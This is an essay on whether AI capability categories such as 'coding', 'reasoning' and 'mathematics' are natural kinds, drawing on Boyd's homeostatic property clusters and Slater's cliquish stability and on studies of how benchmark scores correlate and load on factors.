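# Natural kinds and looping effects in AI capability categories

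## Capability categories and natural kinds

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their developers describe what the models can do by sorting test results under headings. In early September 2026, the release page for a new model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, had tables headed "Coding", "Academic" and "Abstract reasoning", among others. A year earlier, the results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* had a column headed "Capability", with the entries "Reasoning & knowledge", "Mathematics" and "Code generation". (A model card is a developer's document describing a model.) These labels are capability categories, which developers use to group tasks and credit a model with an ability to do them.

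People use capability categories such as coding to predict how a model will do on untested tasks from its results on tested ones. A company that wants a model to maintain its payroll software will not find that software in any published test, so it looks at a coding score and expects a model that scored well to do well on the payroll software too. What justifies that expectation?

OpenAI's coding table gives some reason to ask whether models' scores on one coding test predict their scores on another. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software-engineering jobs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line, the same two models scored 19.1% and 57.9%. A reader who had seen only the DeepSWE scores would have guessed badly about the Terminal-Bench scores. Philosophers of science call groupings that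 do support such guesses natural kinds, and they have long argued about which groupings qualify.

### How a model comes by its scores

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections carry numerical weights. Training gradually adjusts those weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide training into two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and code. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining then adapts it for use. Much of this is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example prompts with good responses. Developers also train models on responses that people have ranked.

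Posttraining now often includes another method, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method needs problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming, but nobody has to show the model how to solve them.

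The pretraining objective rewards only good predictions of the next token, with no separate target for reasoning or coding. Yet Millière and Buckner note that a model trained only to predict text may be able to solve mathematical problems or translate between languages. They add that such abilities often look less mysterious once researchers examine the training data, since a model trained on thousands of chess games, for example, can be expected to produce plausible chess moves. In posttraining, by contrast, developers choose the tasks and can choose them by category.

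A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a model finds its way around unfamiliar environments, and both OpenAI and The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, class it as a benchmark of abstract reasoning. OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and adds in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to match real-world use better and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, gave the same model 63% with one harness and 99% with another, a difference of 36 points. Anyone who uses a score to predict how a model will do on new tasks is therefore assuming that the harness carries over too.

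A capability is what a model can do, as opposed to what it did on a particular test. Millière and Buckner describe this using the distinction cognitive scientists draw between competence and performance in people. They treat performance as evidence of competence, but evidence that further facts can overturn. A high score is misleading if the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data (contamination), or if a superficial pattern in the questions correlates with the right answers. A low score can also be misleading when something unrelated to the ability interferes.

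### Where the headings come from

The headings have mixed origins. "Reasoning" is a word people use to describe one another's minds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces many of the field's central categories, such as memory and attention, to prescientific talk about the mind, at least in English, and AI developers have drawn on the same vocabulary. "Coding", however, names a type of human work.

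The people who build and report benchmarks do not agree on which category each one belongs in. Humanity's Last Exam is a large set of expert-level questions across many subjects. OpenAI puts it under "Academic". Google DeepMind put it under "Reasoning & knowledge" in 2025, but its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) described a verified version as "Multidisciplinary expert reasoning". Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, treats another version as a test of both reasoning and knowledge in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Terminal-Bench has also been categorized in different ways. Google DeepMind describes version 2.1 as a test of coding and version 3.0 as a test of general agent capabilities, while OpenAI puts version 4.0 under "Coding". The versions contain different tasks, so some of these differences may be justified.

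Marketing is the remaining source of capability categories. The French developer Mistral advertises its Mistral Large 4 as "Built for Coders" and offers it with three reasoning modes. Anthropic's release page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports improvements "in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". The benchmarks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* cover "reasoning, math, code, physics, quantum mechanics, and chemistry". These categories overlap, since mathematics involves reasoning and quantum mechanics is part of physics, but Google DeepMind does not present the list as a taxonomy.

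None of this shows that the categories are bad. People used the word "water" long before chemists studied it. Philosophers have questioned particular mental categories, including working memory, but according to the Open Encyclopedia, none of the central ones has been widely rejected, and many philosophers think each has to be examined on its own merits.

### Tasks, models and processes

Before anyone can examine "reasoning" in this way, they have to decide what the category sorts. It may sort tasks into reasoning problems and other problems, or models into those that can reason and those that cannot. It may also sort processes, in which case its members are episodes in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. A natural kind can be a kind of event, such as a hurricane, as well as a kind of object.

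A category can be well founded on one of these readings and not on another. For example, users of Gemini 3.7 Flash can adjust how much "thinking" the model does before it answers, and Google DeepMind describes the setting as a way to control the mix of quality, cost and latency (the delay before an answer arrives). Episodes of reasoning in this sense share a pattern that users can plan around, since more thinking generally costs more and takes more time whatever the subject.

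The same card applies the word "reasoning" to reading complex charts, answering expert questions in many disciplines and doing bioinformatics research. Google DeepMind also credits the model with improvements to its "core reasoning foundation" over the previous version, Gemini 3.6 Flash. If these tasks formed one group, one might expect them to improve together. The expert-question score rose from 51.2% to 53.6%, and the score on bioinformatics problems that humans can solve rose from 80.6% to 87.1%, but the chart score fell from 85.2% to 84.5%. A drop that small may well be noise, and one pair of models is limited evidence. Still, one could consistently hold that reasoning is a sound category of process but a poor category of task.

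Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) applies the phrase "reasoning models" to the whole Gemini series. The label may be useful to customers, but as a category it cannot distinguish between models within the series.

A benchmark score most directly measures how well a model performs on a set of tasks. The claim that the model has an ability needs further evidence, and the stronger claim that a particular process produced its answers needs separate evidence again.

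### Gold, and round green things

A category is projectible when people can reliably expect what they find in some of its members to hold for others they have not examined. Gold is a projectible category, because a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows what to expect of the next. The category of round green things is not projectible, because its members have nothing else in common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls among them, so someone who finds that one round green thing is good to eat has learned nothing about the others.

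A natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and therefore supports inferences of this sort. This definition assumes that the structure explains why the inferences work. Realists about kinds accept this, holding that "gold" works well in predictions because samples of gold really are alike in many further ways. Antirealists agree that some categories work better than others but deny that this is because the categories match real groupings, so they need another explanation of the difference.

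For AI, the test is whether a model's results on some tasks in a category predict its results on the rest well. "Mathematics" met this test poorly in July 2025. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think lists two benchmarks under that heading, one from the AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, and one from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 88.9% on the first and 16.7% on the second. Some drop was to be expected because the Olympiad is harder, but a reader could not have predicted the size of the drop from the heading.

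A failure like this may mean only that the category is too broad. Some philosophers suspect that "memory" combines several kinds, while "episodic memory", the memory of particular events, may be a single kind. Similarly, "competition problems with short numerical answers" might be projectible even if "mathematics" is not.

A capability category is worth having only if its members share something that the test does not itself measure. If we define mathematical ability as whatever a benchmark measures, the score can never be wrong about the ability, but it gives no information about anything else. Critics of intelligence testing have made this complaint about defining intelligence as what IQ tests measure.

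The broad view of natural kinds, which is more useful for AI than the strict one, contrasts them with arbitrary groupings and allows their members to be man-made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) introduces natural kinds as groupings that reflect the structure of nature "rather than the interests and actions of human beings". Read strictly, that might exclude AI capabilities because people build the models, but few philosophers read it so strictly. Vitamin C made in a factory is still vitamin C, and the synthetic element rutherfordium looks like a good candidate for a natural kind. The Open Encyclopedia goes further and allows that artifacts such as canoes, and even groupings that rest on convention, may form kinds. Marriage is a convention, for example, yet in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates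 of imprisonment.

### Essences and overlapping classifications

The chemical elements are the textbook example of natural kinds, and they encourage the idea that every kind must have what philosophers call an essence, a property that all its members have and nothing else has. For an element, this property is the number of protons, which helps explain how the element behaves. Every chlorine atom has seventeen protons and every argon atom has eighteen, with no atom in between. If "coding" were a kind of this sort, every model that can code would share some hidden property that no other model has, and a benchmark would be a way to detect it.

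The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists sharp boundaries among the features that some philosophers require of natural kinds. They argue that where one thing shades smoothly into another, people must have drawn the border, not nature. Capabilities do not seem to meet this requirement, because they come in degrees. The six models in OpenAI's table score between 19.1% and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and anyone separating the models that can code from those that cannot would have to choose where in that range to draw the line.

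A graded score could in principle still reflect an all-or-nothing mechanism, as a defender of essences might reply, but only if models that differ in design and training shared a single internal property. The mechanisms that Millière and Buckner describe are much narrower. They report that researchers have found circuits (parts of a network that are causally responsible for some behaviour) for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. A model may also get the right answer by recalling a solution from its training data or by working one out, and a score based only on the answer does not distinguish the two.

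A category can be a natural kind without having an essence. Many philosophers of science think few natural kinds have essences, at least outside chemistry and physics. The more common view is that the members of a kind share a loose cluster of properties, none of which is strictly required, and that some causal connection among the properties explains why they occur together.

Essentialists often expect kinds to form a hierarchy too, so that two kinds overlap only if one contains the other. But capability categories overlap freely. OpenAI lists Terminal-Bench Science, which tests models on scientific research workflows, under "Academic", and the main Terminal-Bench under "Coding". Repairing a faulty physics simulation is both a coding task and a physics task, and if the program is long enough, it also tests how much text the model can handle at once.

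The philosopher John Dupré has argued that this sort of overlap is normal and harmless. In 1993 he set out a view he called promiscuous realism, which holds that the world is so complex that countless ways of classifying it can be correct, depending on what the classifier wants to know. For example, ordinary speakers count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists place neither in the genus *Lilium*. On Dupré's view, both groups are right, because each classification follows real similarities among plants. He finds the same thing within biology, where different methods of classification divide organisms into species in different ways. He maintains that this is still realism because the similarities exist whether or not anyone takes an interest in them.

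If Dupré is right, nobody needs to decide whether the broken simulation "really" belongs to coding or to physics. But his promiscuous realism is less permissive than its name suggests. Medieval physicians' classification of the four humours served an interest, and medicine dropped it because it did not support good predictions. "Coding" and "reasoning" must each support good predictions too, and if either does, the reason still needs explaining.

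One hypothesis is that capability categories pick out groupings that exist in the models regardless of how anyone classifies them. This might be true if capabilities fit Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, as clusters of properties that some mechanism holds together. The rival hypothesis is that developers create and change the groupings by training models toward the categories and their benchmarks. The groupings would then resemble the kinds of people that Ian Hacking described, whose members change in response to being classified.

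## Homeostatic property clusters

Biological species were a hard case for the view that natural kinds need essences, because biologists make reliable predictions about species but have found no essence that defines one. The American philosopher Richard Boyd addressed this problem in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) by treating many such groupings as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because something causes them to. Physiologists use "homeostasis" for the processes that keep a body's temperature or blood chemistry near a steady level. Boyd borrowed the word for whatever keeps a cluster of properties together.

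In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes a 2010 remark that philosophers of science had come as close to consensus on the homeostatic property cluster view as philosophers ever do, but he argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's.

### Boyd's definition

A kind of this sort has to meet three conditions, and horses show what each one asks for.

The properties of a homeostatic property cluster kind have to cluster as a matter of fact. Horses typically have four legs and three gaits, eat plants, lead complex social lives and are prey for other animals. Logic does not require these properties to occur together in the way it requires bachelors to be unmarried, but they do, and many other combinations never occur. De Canson points out in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that there are plenty of animals with four legs and three gaits, and plenty with two legs and five gaits (humans), but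 none with two legs and three gaits.

Something also has to cause the clustering. For species, Boyd listed homeostatic mechanisms including interbreeding within a population, isolation from other populations, shared selection pressures, limits on how an embryo can develop, and the changes organisms make to their surroundings. *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014) describes another mechanism, the very stringent requirements that a new gene must meet, which keep the gene pool of a sexually reproducing species steady over time.

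As de Canson notes, Boyd also allowed for clusters in which some of the properties favour the others, without a separate underlying mechanism, although most later writers ignore this option. It could matter for capability categories, because skill at finding errors in programs might help a model to write programs, and vice versa, without a separate mechanism that produces both skills.

Finally, the name of the kind applies to things that have most of the properties. A horse that loses a leg is still a horse. Boyd accepted that some cases would be borderline, and thought that a sharper definition would mislead scientists in some of them. Since kinds of this sort don't need sharp boundaries, the smooth spread of scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is not an objection to treating coding as one.

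Two medical categories show why the causal condition matters. Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, gives the example of chickenpox, in which a spotty rash, a temperature, aches and loss of appetite occur together because one virus causes them all. Doctors also diagnose "fever of unknown origin", but according to de Canson, patients with this diagnosis share only a symptom. Doctors can predict a good deal about a patient's coming week from a diagnosis of chickenpox, but not from one of fever of unknown origin.

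### Why causes matter for prediction

Boyd's accommodation thesis is that a category supports induction, or inference from examined cases to unexamined ones, when people have fitted the category to the causal structure of the world.

*Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that shows why an observed pattern might not be enough to justify a prediction. Suppose a roulette wheel lands on red a hundred times in a row, and someone watches the first fifty spins. The pattern is real and will continue for another fifty. Still, a watcher who knows that the wheel is fair has no reason to bet on red, because nothing makes the next spin resemble the earlier ones. A watcher who found a magnet under the wheel would have a reason. If Boyd is right, a buyer who relies on a model's coding score similarly needs something that ties success on the tested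 programs to success on others.

The thesis also gives human interests a role. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe Boyd's kinds as the product of an interplay between what classifiers want and what nature is like. People choose what they want to predict, but which categories allow those predictions depends on the world. Boyd argued that social kinds deserve the same treatment wherever they are important in explanation or induction.

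Ian Hacking (1991), whose idea of looping effects is the basis for the rival hypothesis about capability categories, found "many merits" in Boyd's clusters. He thought they arguably defended John Stuart Mill's view that a real kind has an almost inexhaustible number of properties that do not follow from one another.

### Stability without a mechanism

Slater thinks Boyd was wrong to require a mechanism. He argues that a category is useful for prediction because its properties stay together, and that a mechanism is neither enough to ensure this nor always necessary.

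Slater argues that a homeostatic mechanism is not enough, using the thermostat in his guest room as an example. A thermostat is a clear case of a homeostatic mechanism, but it keeps the room comfortable only while it has power, and the wiring may be unreliable. He could build a robot to switch it back on whenever it fails, but the robot might fail too. At some point one has to say that the arrangement is stable enough for the guests, and Slater would rather say that at the start.

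Slater uses fruit flies to show that a mechanism is not always necessary. *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical but do not interbreed. If their whole genus is a natural kind, as Boyd thought it might be, interbreeding cannot hold it together. Common ancestry explains why the flies are alike, but Slater objects that ancestry does not actively maintain the likeness. The shared traits persist because nothing has disturbed them. He also considers species in which natural selection favours the extremes over the middle and is slowly pulling the members apart. An ecologist who studies such a species over a few decades can still rely on its members being alike.

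Slater therefore defines kinds by what he calls cliquish stability. If Peg, Quinn, Ralph, Sarah and Tim form a clique, anyone who spots the first three at the mall can expect the other two to be nearby. To state this exactly, let a kind φ have the properties P, Q, R, S and T. Write [φ]x to say that x has a good many of them, and [φ₁]x, [φ₂]x and so on to say that x has some smaller selection, such as P, R and T. The cluster is cliquishly stable when, for every x and for many of these selections,

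p □→ ([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) and ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) and so on.

The double arrow means "makes it probable that", and the boxed arrow means "if p had been true, this would still hold". Here p can be anything consistent with the laws of nature and with the probable connections themselves, provided it is relevant to the inquiry. The condition must also hold when several such suppositions are nested.

The relevance clause is important because it excludes possibilities that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Slater borrows an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, the generalisation that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A. Lange traces it to an accident: the small group thought to have crossed from Siberia lacked the gene for type B. Slightly different weather twelve thousand years ago might have changed that. An emergency doctor can ignore this possibility because her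 choice of treatment can't affect past weather.

For "reasoning", the properties would be success on various kinds of reasoning problem. The category would be cliquishly stable if models that solve some kinds usually solve the rest, and would still have done so with a different harness or a tighter limit on answer length. The time of year of the test would hardly matter.

Boyd's defenders can reply that they too can restrict a mechanism to the conditions in which it works, which would deal with the thermostat. Slater answers that if they mean a mechanism stable enough for the norms and interests of the science in question, their account seems to be converging on his own, which he welcomes. De Canson appeals to medical practice. When doctors find symptoms that tend to occur together, researchers assume that some mechanism produces them and look for it. She thinks this assumption is sound for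 diseases even if it fails for chemical elements, where atoms share a number of protons but no process is needed to explain why they are alike. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, instead identifies how natural a kind is only with how projectible it is.

Slater seems to be right about the definition, but with AI models it would be risky to stop looking for the mechanism. Developers replace their models every few months and change how they train them. Skills that occur together in all of today's models may do so only because developers currently train in similar ways. Someone who knows the cause can judge whether the next model will share it. Slater also allows that finding a mechanism may be an important part of finding out whether a cluster is stable.

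### Where one mechanism ends

Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that researchers rely partly on convention when they choose which mechanisms define a kind, decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins. If so, mechanisms cannot provide a neutral way to choose between rival classifications, and researchers who consult different mechanisms may divide what others treat as a single kind.

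For example, the processes that maintain a liver cell in one person are physically separate from those in another, so the two cells belong to one kind only if those processes are of the same type. We then need to explain what makes them the same type. If the explanation is that a further mechanism of a single type produces them both, we would then have to explain what makes that mechanism a single type. Saying instead that the processes have the same kinds of parts doing the same kinds of things assumes that we already know what a kind is.

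The same difficulty would arise for two language models that both write working programs. They share a mechanism if we describe them broadly, as networks that learned from large amounts of code, but not if we describe them connection by connection, because separately trained networks end up with different weights.

Lange suggests that the regress might stop at some level where the kinds have essences. Slater grants that this could happen but sees no reason to expect it in biology, where the lower levels are as varied as the higher ones. In *Interpreting Continuism as a Mechanistic Thesis*, Camillo cites Craver's critique as one reason to prefer a more modest view, on which a natural kind only has to match the causal structure of the world in some way.

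Craver still saw a role for mechanisms. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), he, the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, and the psychologist Peter Zachar recommended a version of Boyd's account for psychiatry, in which kinds are fuzzy and mechanisms operate at several levels. They called psychiatric disorders "objectively grounded" features of the mind and brain.

Boyle's reply is the most useful here. Following Magnus, she defines natural kinds as the categories a field needs to predict and explain well. Cuttlefish is such a category for biology but not for physics. She argues that whether anyone studies biology depends on our interests, but whether biologists need the category of cuttlefish does not. Craver's point still holds in a weaker form. Two analysts may draw the boundary of "coding" differently because they want to predict different things, but once each has said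 what they want to predict, the results can show that either is wrong.

### A steady state or a steady path

All of this treats a kind as something that stays roughly as it is. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, think that many kinds are better understood as paths of development. A homeorhetic system returns to its course after a disturbance, whereas a homeostatic system returns to its state. They use the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. If a small push sends the ball up the side of its valley, it rolls back. At a fork, a small push can decide which valley the ball enters, and crossing to the other valley is hard after that.

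On this account, a new kind begins at a tipping point where courses diverge, and its members belong together because they are on the same course, even if they do not look alike at any one time. Serpico and Guala apply this to preindustrial farming states. In the theory they draw on, a growing population at first produces a growing surplus, but the ruling class and state spending also grow, and eventually the surplus runs short. Some states then collapse, some enter a long period of internal strife, and some conquer new territory and continue to grow. Just after the tipping point, a state headed for collapse may resemble a future empire more than its own later condition. A historian who sorted states by their properties at that time would group the two together and predict their futures badly.

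They make a similar point about cancer. Tumour cells vary a great deal, even within one patient, and the disturbance that made them cancerous may no longer be what keeps them cancerous. Researchers who look for one mutation behind all the shared properties can therefore miss what makes the disease persist.

Serpico and Guala present their account as a complement to Boyd's. A system may stay steady for a long time between tipping points, and they agree that property clusters support good predictions during such periods. They also admit that researchers can often locate a tipping point only afterwards, and that the choice of which variables to track, and how finely, still depends on human interests. A follower of Boyd could accept most of this and add that whatever keeps a system on its course is itself a causal mechanism.

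A released language model is close to the steady case, because its weights stay fixed until someone trains it further. Training is better described as a path, because two networks with the same score halfway through could go on to develop different abilities, and someone who compared only their scores could not tell.

### Mechanisms inside and outside the members

Several of the mechanisms Boyd lists lie outside the individual animal. Interbreeding is a relation between animals, and selection pressures come largely from their surroundings. His treatment of social kinds likewise allows customs and institutions to hold a cluster together.

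The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks that something inside the members of a kind must partly explain why generalisations about the kind are true. In a passage that Slater quotes, his example is that Indian rhinos have two horns. (They have one, but the argument does not depend on the number.) Devitt argues that something about the nature of the group must make such a generalisation true, given the environment, and concludes that it is an underlying property of the animals, probably a largely genetic one. "What else could it be?" he asks. Jonathan Tsou, a philosopher of science who has written on psychiatric categories, also thinks that an account of kinds should include some intrinsic properties, which a thing has in itself and not through its relations to other things.

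*Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* answers that no internal feature of an organism can define its species, because other members may lack the feature or their descendants may lose it. Slater adds that property clusters need not all have the same type of explanation. These replies count against a single defining property inside every member, but they do not show that outside mechanisms alone could explain a cluster. Devitt's claim that a rhino's horns depend partly on what is inside the rhino is hard to dispute.

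Which capability categories qualify as homeostatic property clusters depends partly on whether mechanisms outside the models count. Suppose models good at one type of programming task are usually good at others only because every developer trains on the same range of tasks. If outside mechanisms count, coding could be a cluster maintained by developers' shared training practices. If the members must share something intrinsic, researchers would also have to find a common structure or process inside the networks to show that coding qualifies.

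De Canson distinguishes historical causes from underlying ones. Smoking may give one person lung cancer and another heart disease. The diseases share a historical cause but differ because different processes now sustain them. Training is a historical cause of what a model can do, and two models with similar training might still solve the same problem by different internal means. Outside mechanisms also stop working when circumstances change. Slater mentions cells whose properties may hold together in the body but not in a Petri dish. A cluster that depends on developers' habits would support sound predictions only as long as those habits last.

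### Asking whether a machine has a human capacity

"Reasoning" raises a further problem, because people applied the word to one another long before they applied it to machines. Boyle studies disputes over whether nonhumans have some capacity that humans have. For instance, researchers found that rats will free a trapped companion for no material benefit, and took this as a sign of something like empathy. Critics replied that the rats might be acting to relieve their own distress. Defenders said that this standard was too strict even for people. Both sides had the same evidence, and it became unclear what would settle the matter.

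Her example from AI is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators thought no human would have played its 37th move in the second game, and many called the move creative. One reason to consider the program creative is that it searched through possible continuations, which resembles how people imagine what might happen next. But it could not play even minor variants of Go, and some people think creativity has to extend to new kinds of problem.

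Boyle proposes to read such questions as questions about whether the nonhuman's capacity and ours belong to the same natural kind. This turns an argument about a word into one that evidence can bear on. It also explains why well-informed people give different answers, since different fields sort things into kinds differently. For example, geneticists and ecologists can classify the brown bears of Alaska's ABC islands differently without either field being mistaken. The bears descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can interbreed with both, so geneticists have grounds to count them as polar bears. Ecologists do not, because the bears live differently from polar bears and are the wrong colour for the ice.

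How finely a researcher describes the mechanism also matters. In humans, imagining the future depends on the hippocampus, which AlphaGo lacks. AlphaGo therefore has no "mental simulation" if the term means a process in the hippocampus, but it may have it if the term means processing information by working through possible outcomes before acting. Boyle thinks the right level of detail depends on what one is trying to predict or explain, so she advises researchers who disagree to first ask each other why they want to know. A neurologist who hopes to learn about brain damage from a language model needs a fine description, while a company that wants a model to check its contracts can use a coarse one.

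Sometimes investigating a category undermines it. Psychologists long looked for insight in animals, where insight means suddenly solving a problem after being stuck. Work on both animals and people has since raised doubts about whether a single process produces these sudden solutions. Boyle describes three possible responses: insight does not exist, it is a mixture of unrelated processes, or it exists but is really a feeling that accompanies the solution. All three are also possible for "reasoning" in language models, and the third suggests that the word might turn out to name something real, but not what its users had in mind.

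### Tests for "reasoning"

Boyd's account turns the question about "reasoning" into three tests that researchers can carry out.

If "reasoning" names a homeostatic property cluster, models that solve some kinds of reasoning problem should tend to solve the others, and this link should be stronger than the link between reasoning problems and other tasks. If good models are simply better at every task, the cluster is real but "reasoning" is the wrong name for it. Correlations between benchmark scores are the obvious way to test this.

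Something must cause the clustering. Skills might support one another, or a shared process inside the network might produce them. If Boyd is right that outside mechanisms can count, developers' training practices might instead keep the skills together. Leaked test questions would also cause high scores, but not on problems outside the leak.

The category also has to help people predict a model's results on kinds of problems nobody has yet tried on it. Someone who uses the category to make these predictions from the model's results on other reasoning problems should be right more often than someone who ignores it. This is the hardest test to pass by accident, and it requires new problems because a category designed to fit existing scores will fit them.

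## Whether benchmark scores group as the categories say

Researchers can test whether benchmark scores group under labels such as "reasoning" and "mathematics" by using two checks that psychologists apply to tests of personality and intelligence. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different traits.

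*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how a category could pass only the first check. Suppose models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, predicted their scores on the harder FrontierMath well, but predicted those on a geography quiz just as well. That would be evidence of general skill at benchmarks rather than specifically mathematical ability.

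### Correlations within and across categories

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. People who compare benchmarks often use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. It is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, about 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

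Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted 17 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and computed the rank correlation for every pair. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. Epoch's notes on method list these figures in the opposite order, but its summary assigns them this way and describes correlations across categories as "nearly as high" as those within. The categories therefore make a small difference in the expected direction.

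The gap is also uncertain, because Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair. With five models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.9, a change almost as large as the gap between the medians. But medians over 136 pairs are steadier than the correlation for any single pair.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found even less separation. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge. They sorted these 17 under four headings, mostly by what each benchmark's designers wanted it to measure. Model rankings often agreed as closely between benchmarks under different headings as between benchmarks under the same heading, so the headings did poorly on the discriminant check. Desai and colleagues left out tasks that need more than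 one exchange with the model, including long programming jobs like those in Terminal-Bench, so their result counts more against "reasoning" and "knowledge" than against "coding".

Models often ranked quite differently on two safety benchmarks in the same category, so strong agreement between benchmarks is not inevitable. BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, may be in the wrong category. Developers use it to measure bias, and it is often the only bias benchmark reported in a commercial release. But accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks.

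Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same design, such as multiple-choice questions, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks under the same heading. An experiment by Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, suggests how this could happen. They gave models the same 200 abstract puzzles in two formats, one with eight answer options and one with a blank to fill in. Without the options, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%, while GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5%. Claude's change is too large to be noise, though GPT-5's could be. If most reasoning benchmarks were multiple-choice and most coding benchmarks asked for a program, the scores within each group might correlate because of format alone.

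### One large factor

Seventeen benchmarks make 136 pairs, which is a lot to take in. Factor analysis summarises them by looking for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations at once. With a single factor, the assumption is that for each benchmark

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. The remainder covers what is specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. With several factors, a benchmark has a separate loading on each. If the usual labels were right, an analyst would expect one factor with high loadings on mathematics benchmarks and low loadings elsewhere, another with high loadings only on coding benchmarks, and so on.

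Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores with the most variance, or spread, across models. Unlike factor analysis, it does not separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. According to Kearns, they analysed the results of 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The reasoning factor had high loadings on mathematics benchmarks and on others, including BBQ. This is only weak support for "reasoning" as a category, because 29 models are very few for 34 tasks and the analysis did not fit the data well by the usual standards. The names are also a matter of interpretation.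 *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same three factors as linguistic understanding, reasoning and memorisation.

In larger samples, one factor has usually dominated. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to group the benchmark scores of 591 models by categories from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor, which had high loadings on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and needed only one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance and had a loading above 0.76 on every benchmark. By comparison, the first component of human test scores typically accounts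 for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six arrangements of factors using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. They chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. Each separate factor covers only what is specific to one benchmark, so these factors don't support categories that span several.

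A general factor this strong makes one proposed test of "reasoning" very hard to pass. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends that researchers start from a theory of how abilities relate to one another, then check that reasoning scores correlate with scores for related abilities, such as working memory, but not with scores for distinct ones, such as social intelligence. Starting from a theory is a good idea because it prevents researchers from choosing categories to suit the results. But if better models are better at nearly everything, reasoning scores will correlate with social intelligence scores too, even if the two abilities are distinct. It seems fairer to require only that this correlation be weaker than the correlations with related abilities.

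Not every test follows the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave models Raven's matrices, picture puzzles that psychologists use as a standard measure of abstract reasoning, in which the test-taker completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, but correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles. "Abstract visual puzzles" might therefore pass both checks where "reasoning" does not. However, the 0.87 correlation is based on only six models, and trouble reading images may explain the 0.09, since models generally did better on the text versions of the researchers' tests.

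### The "Claudiness" dimension

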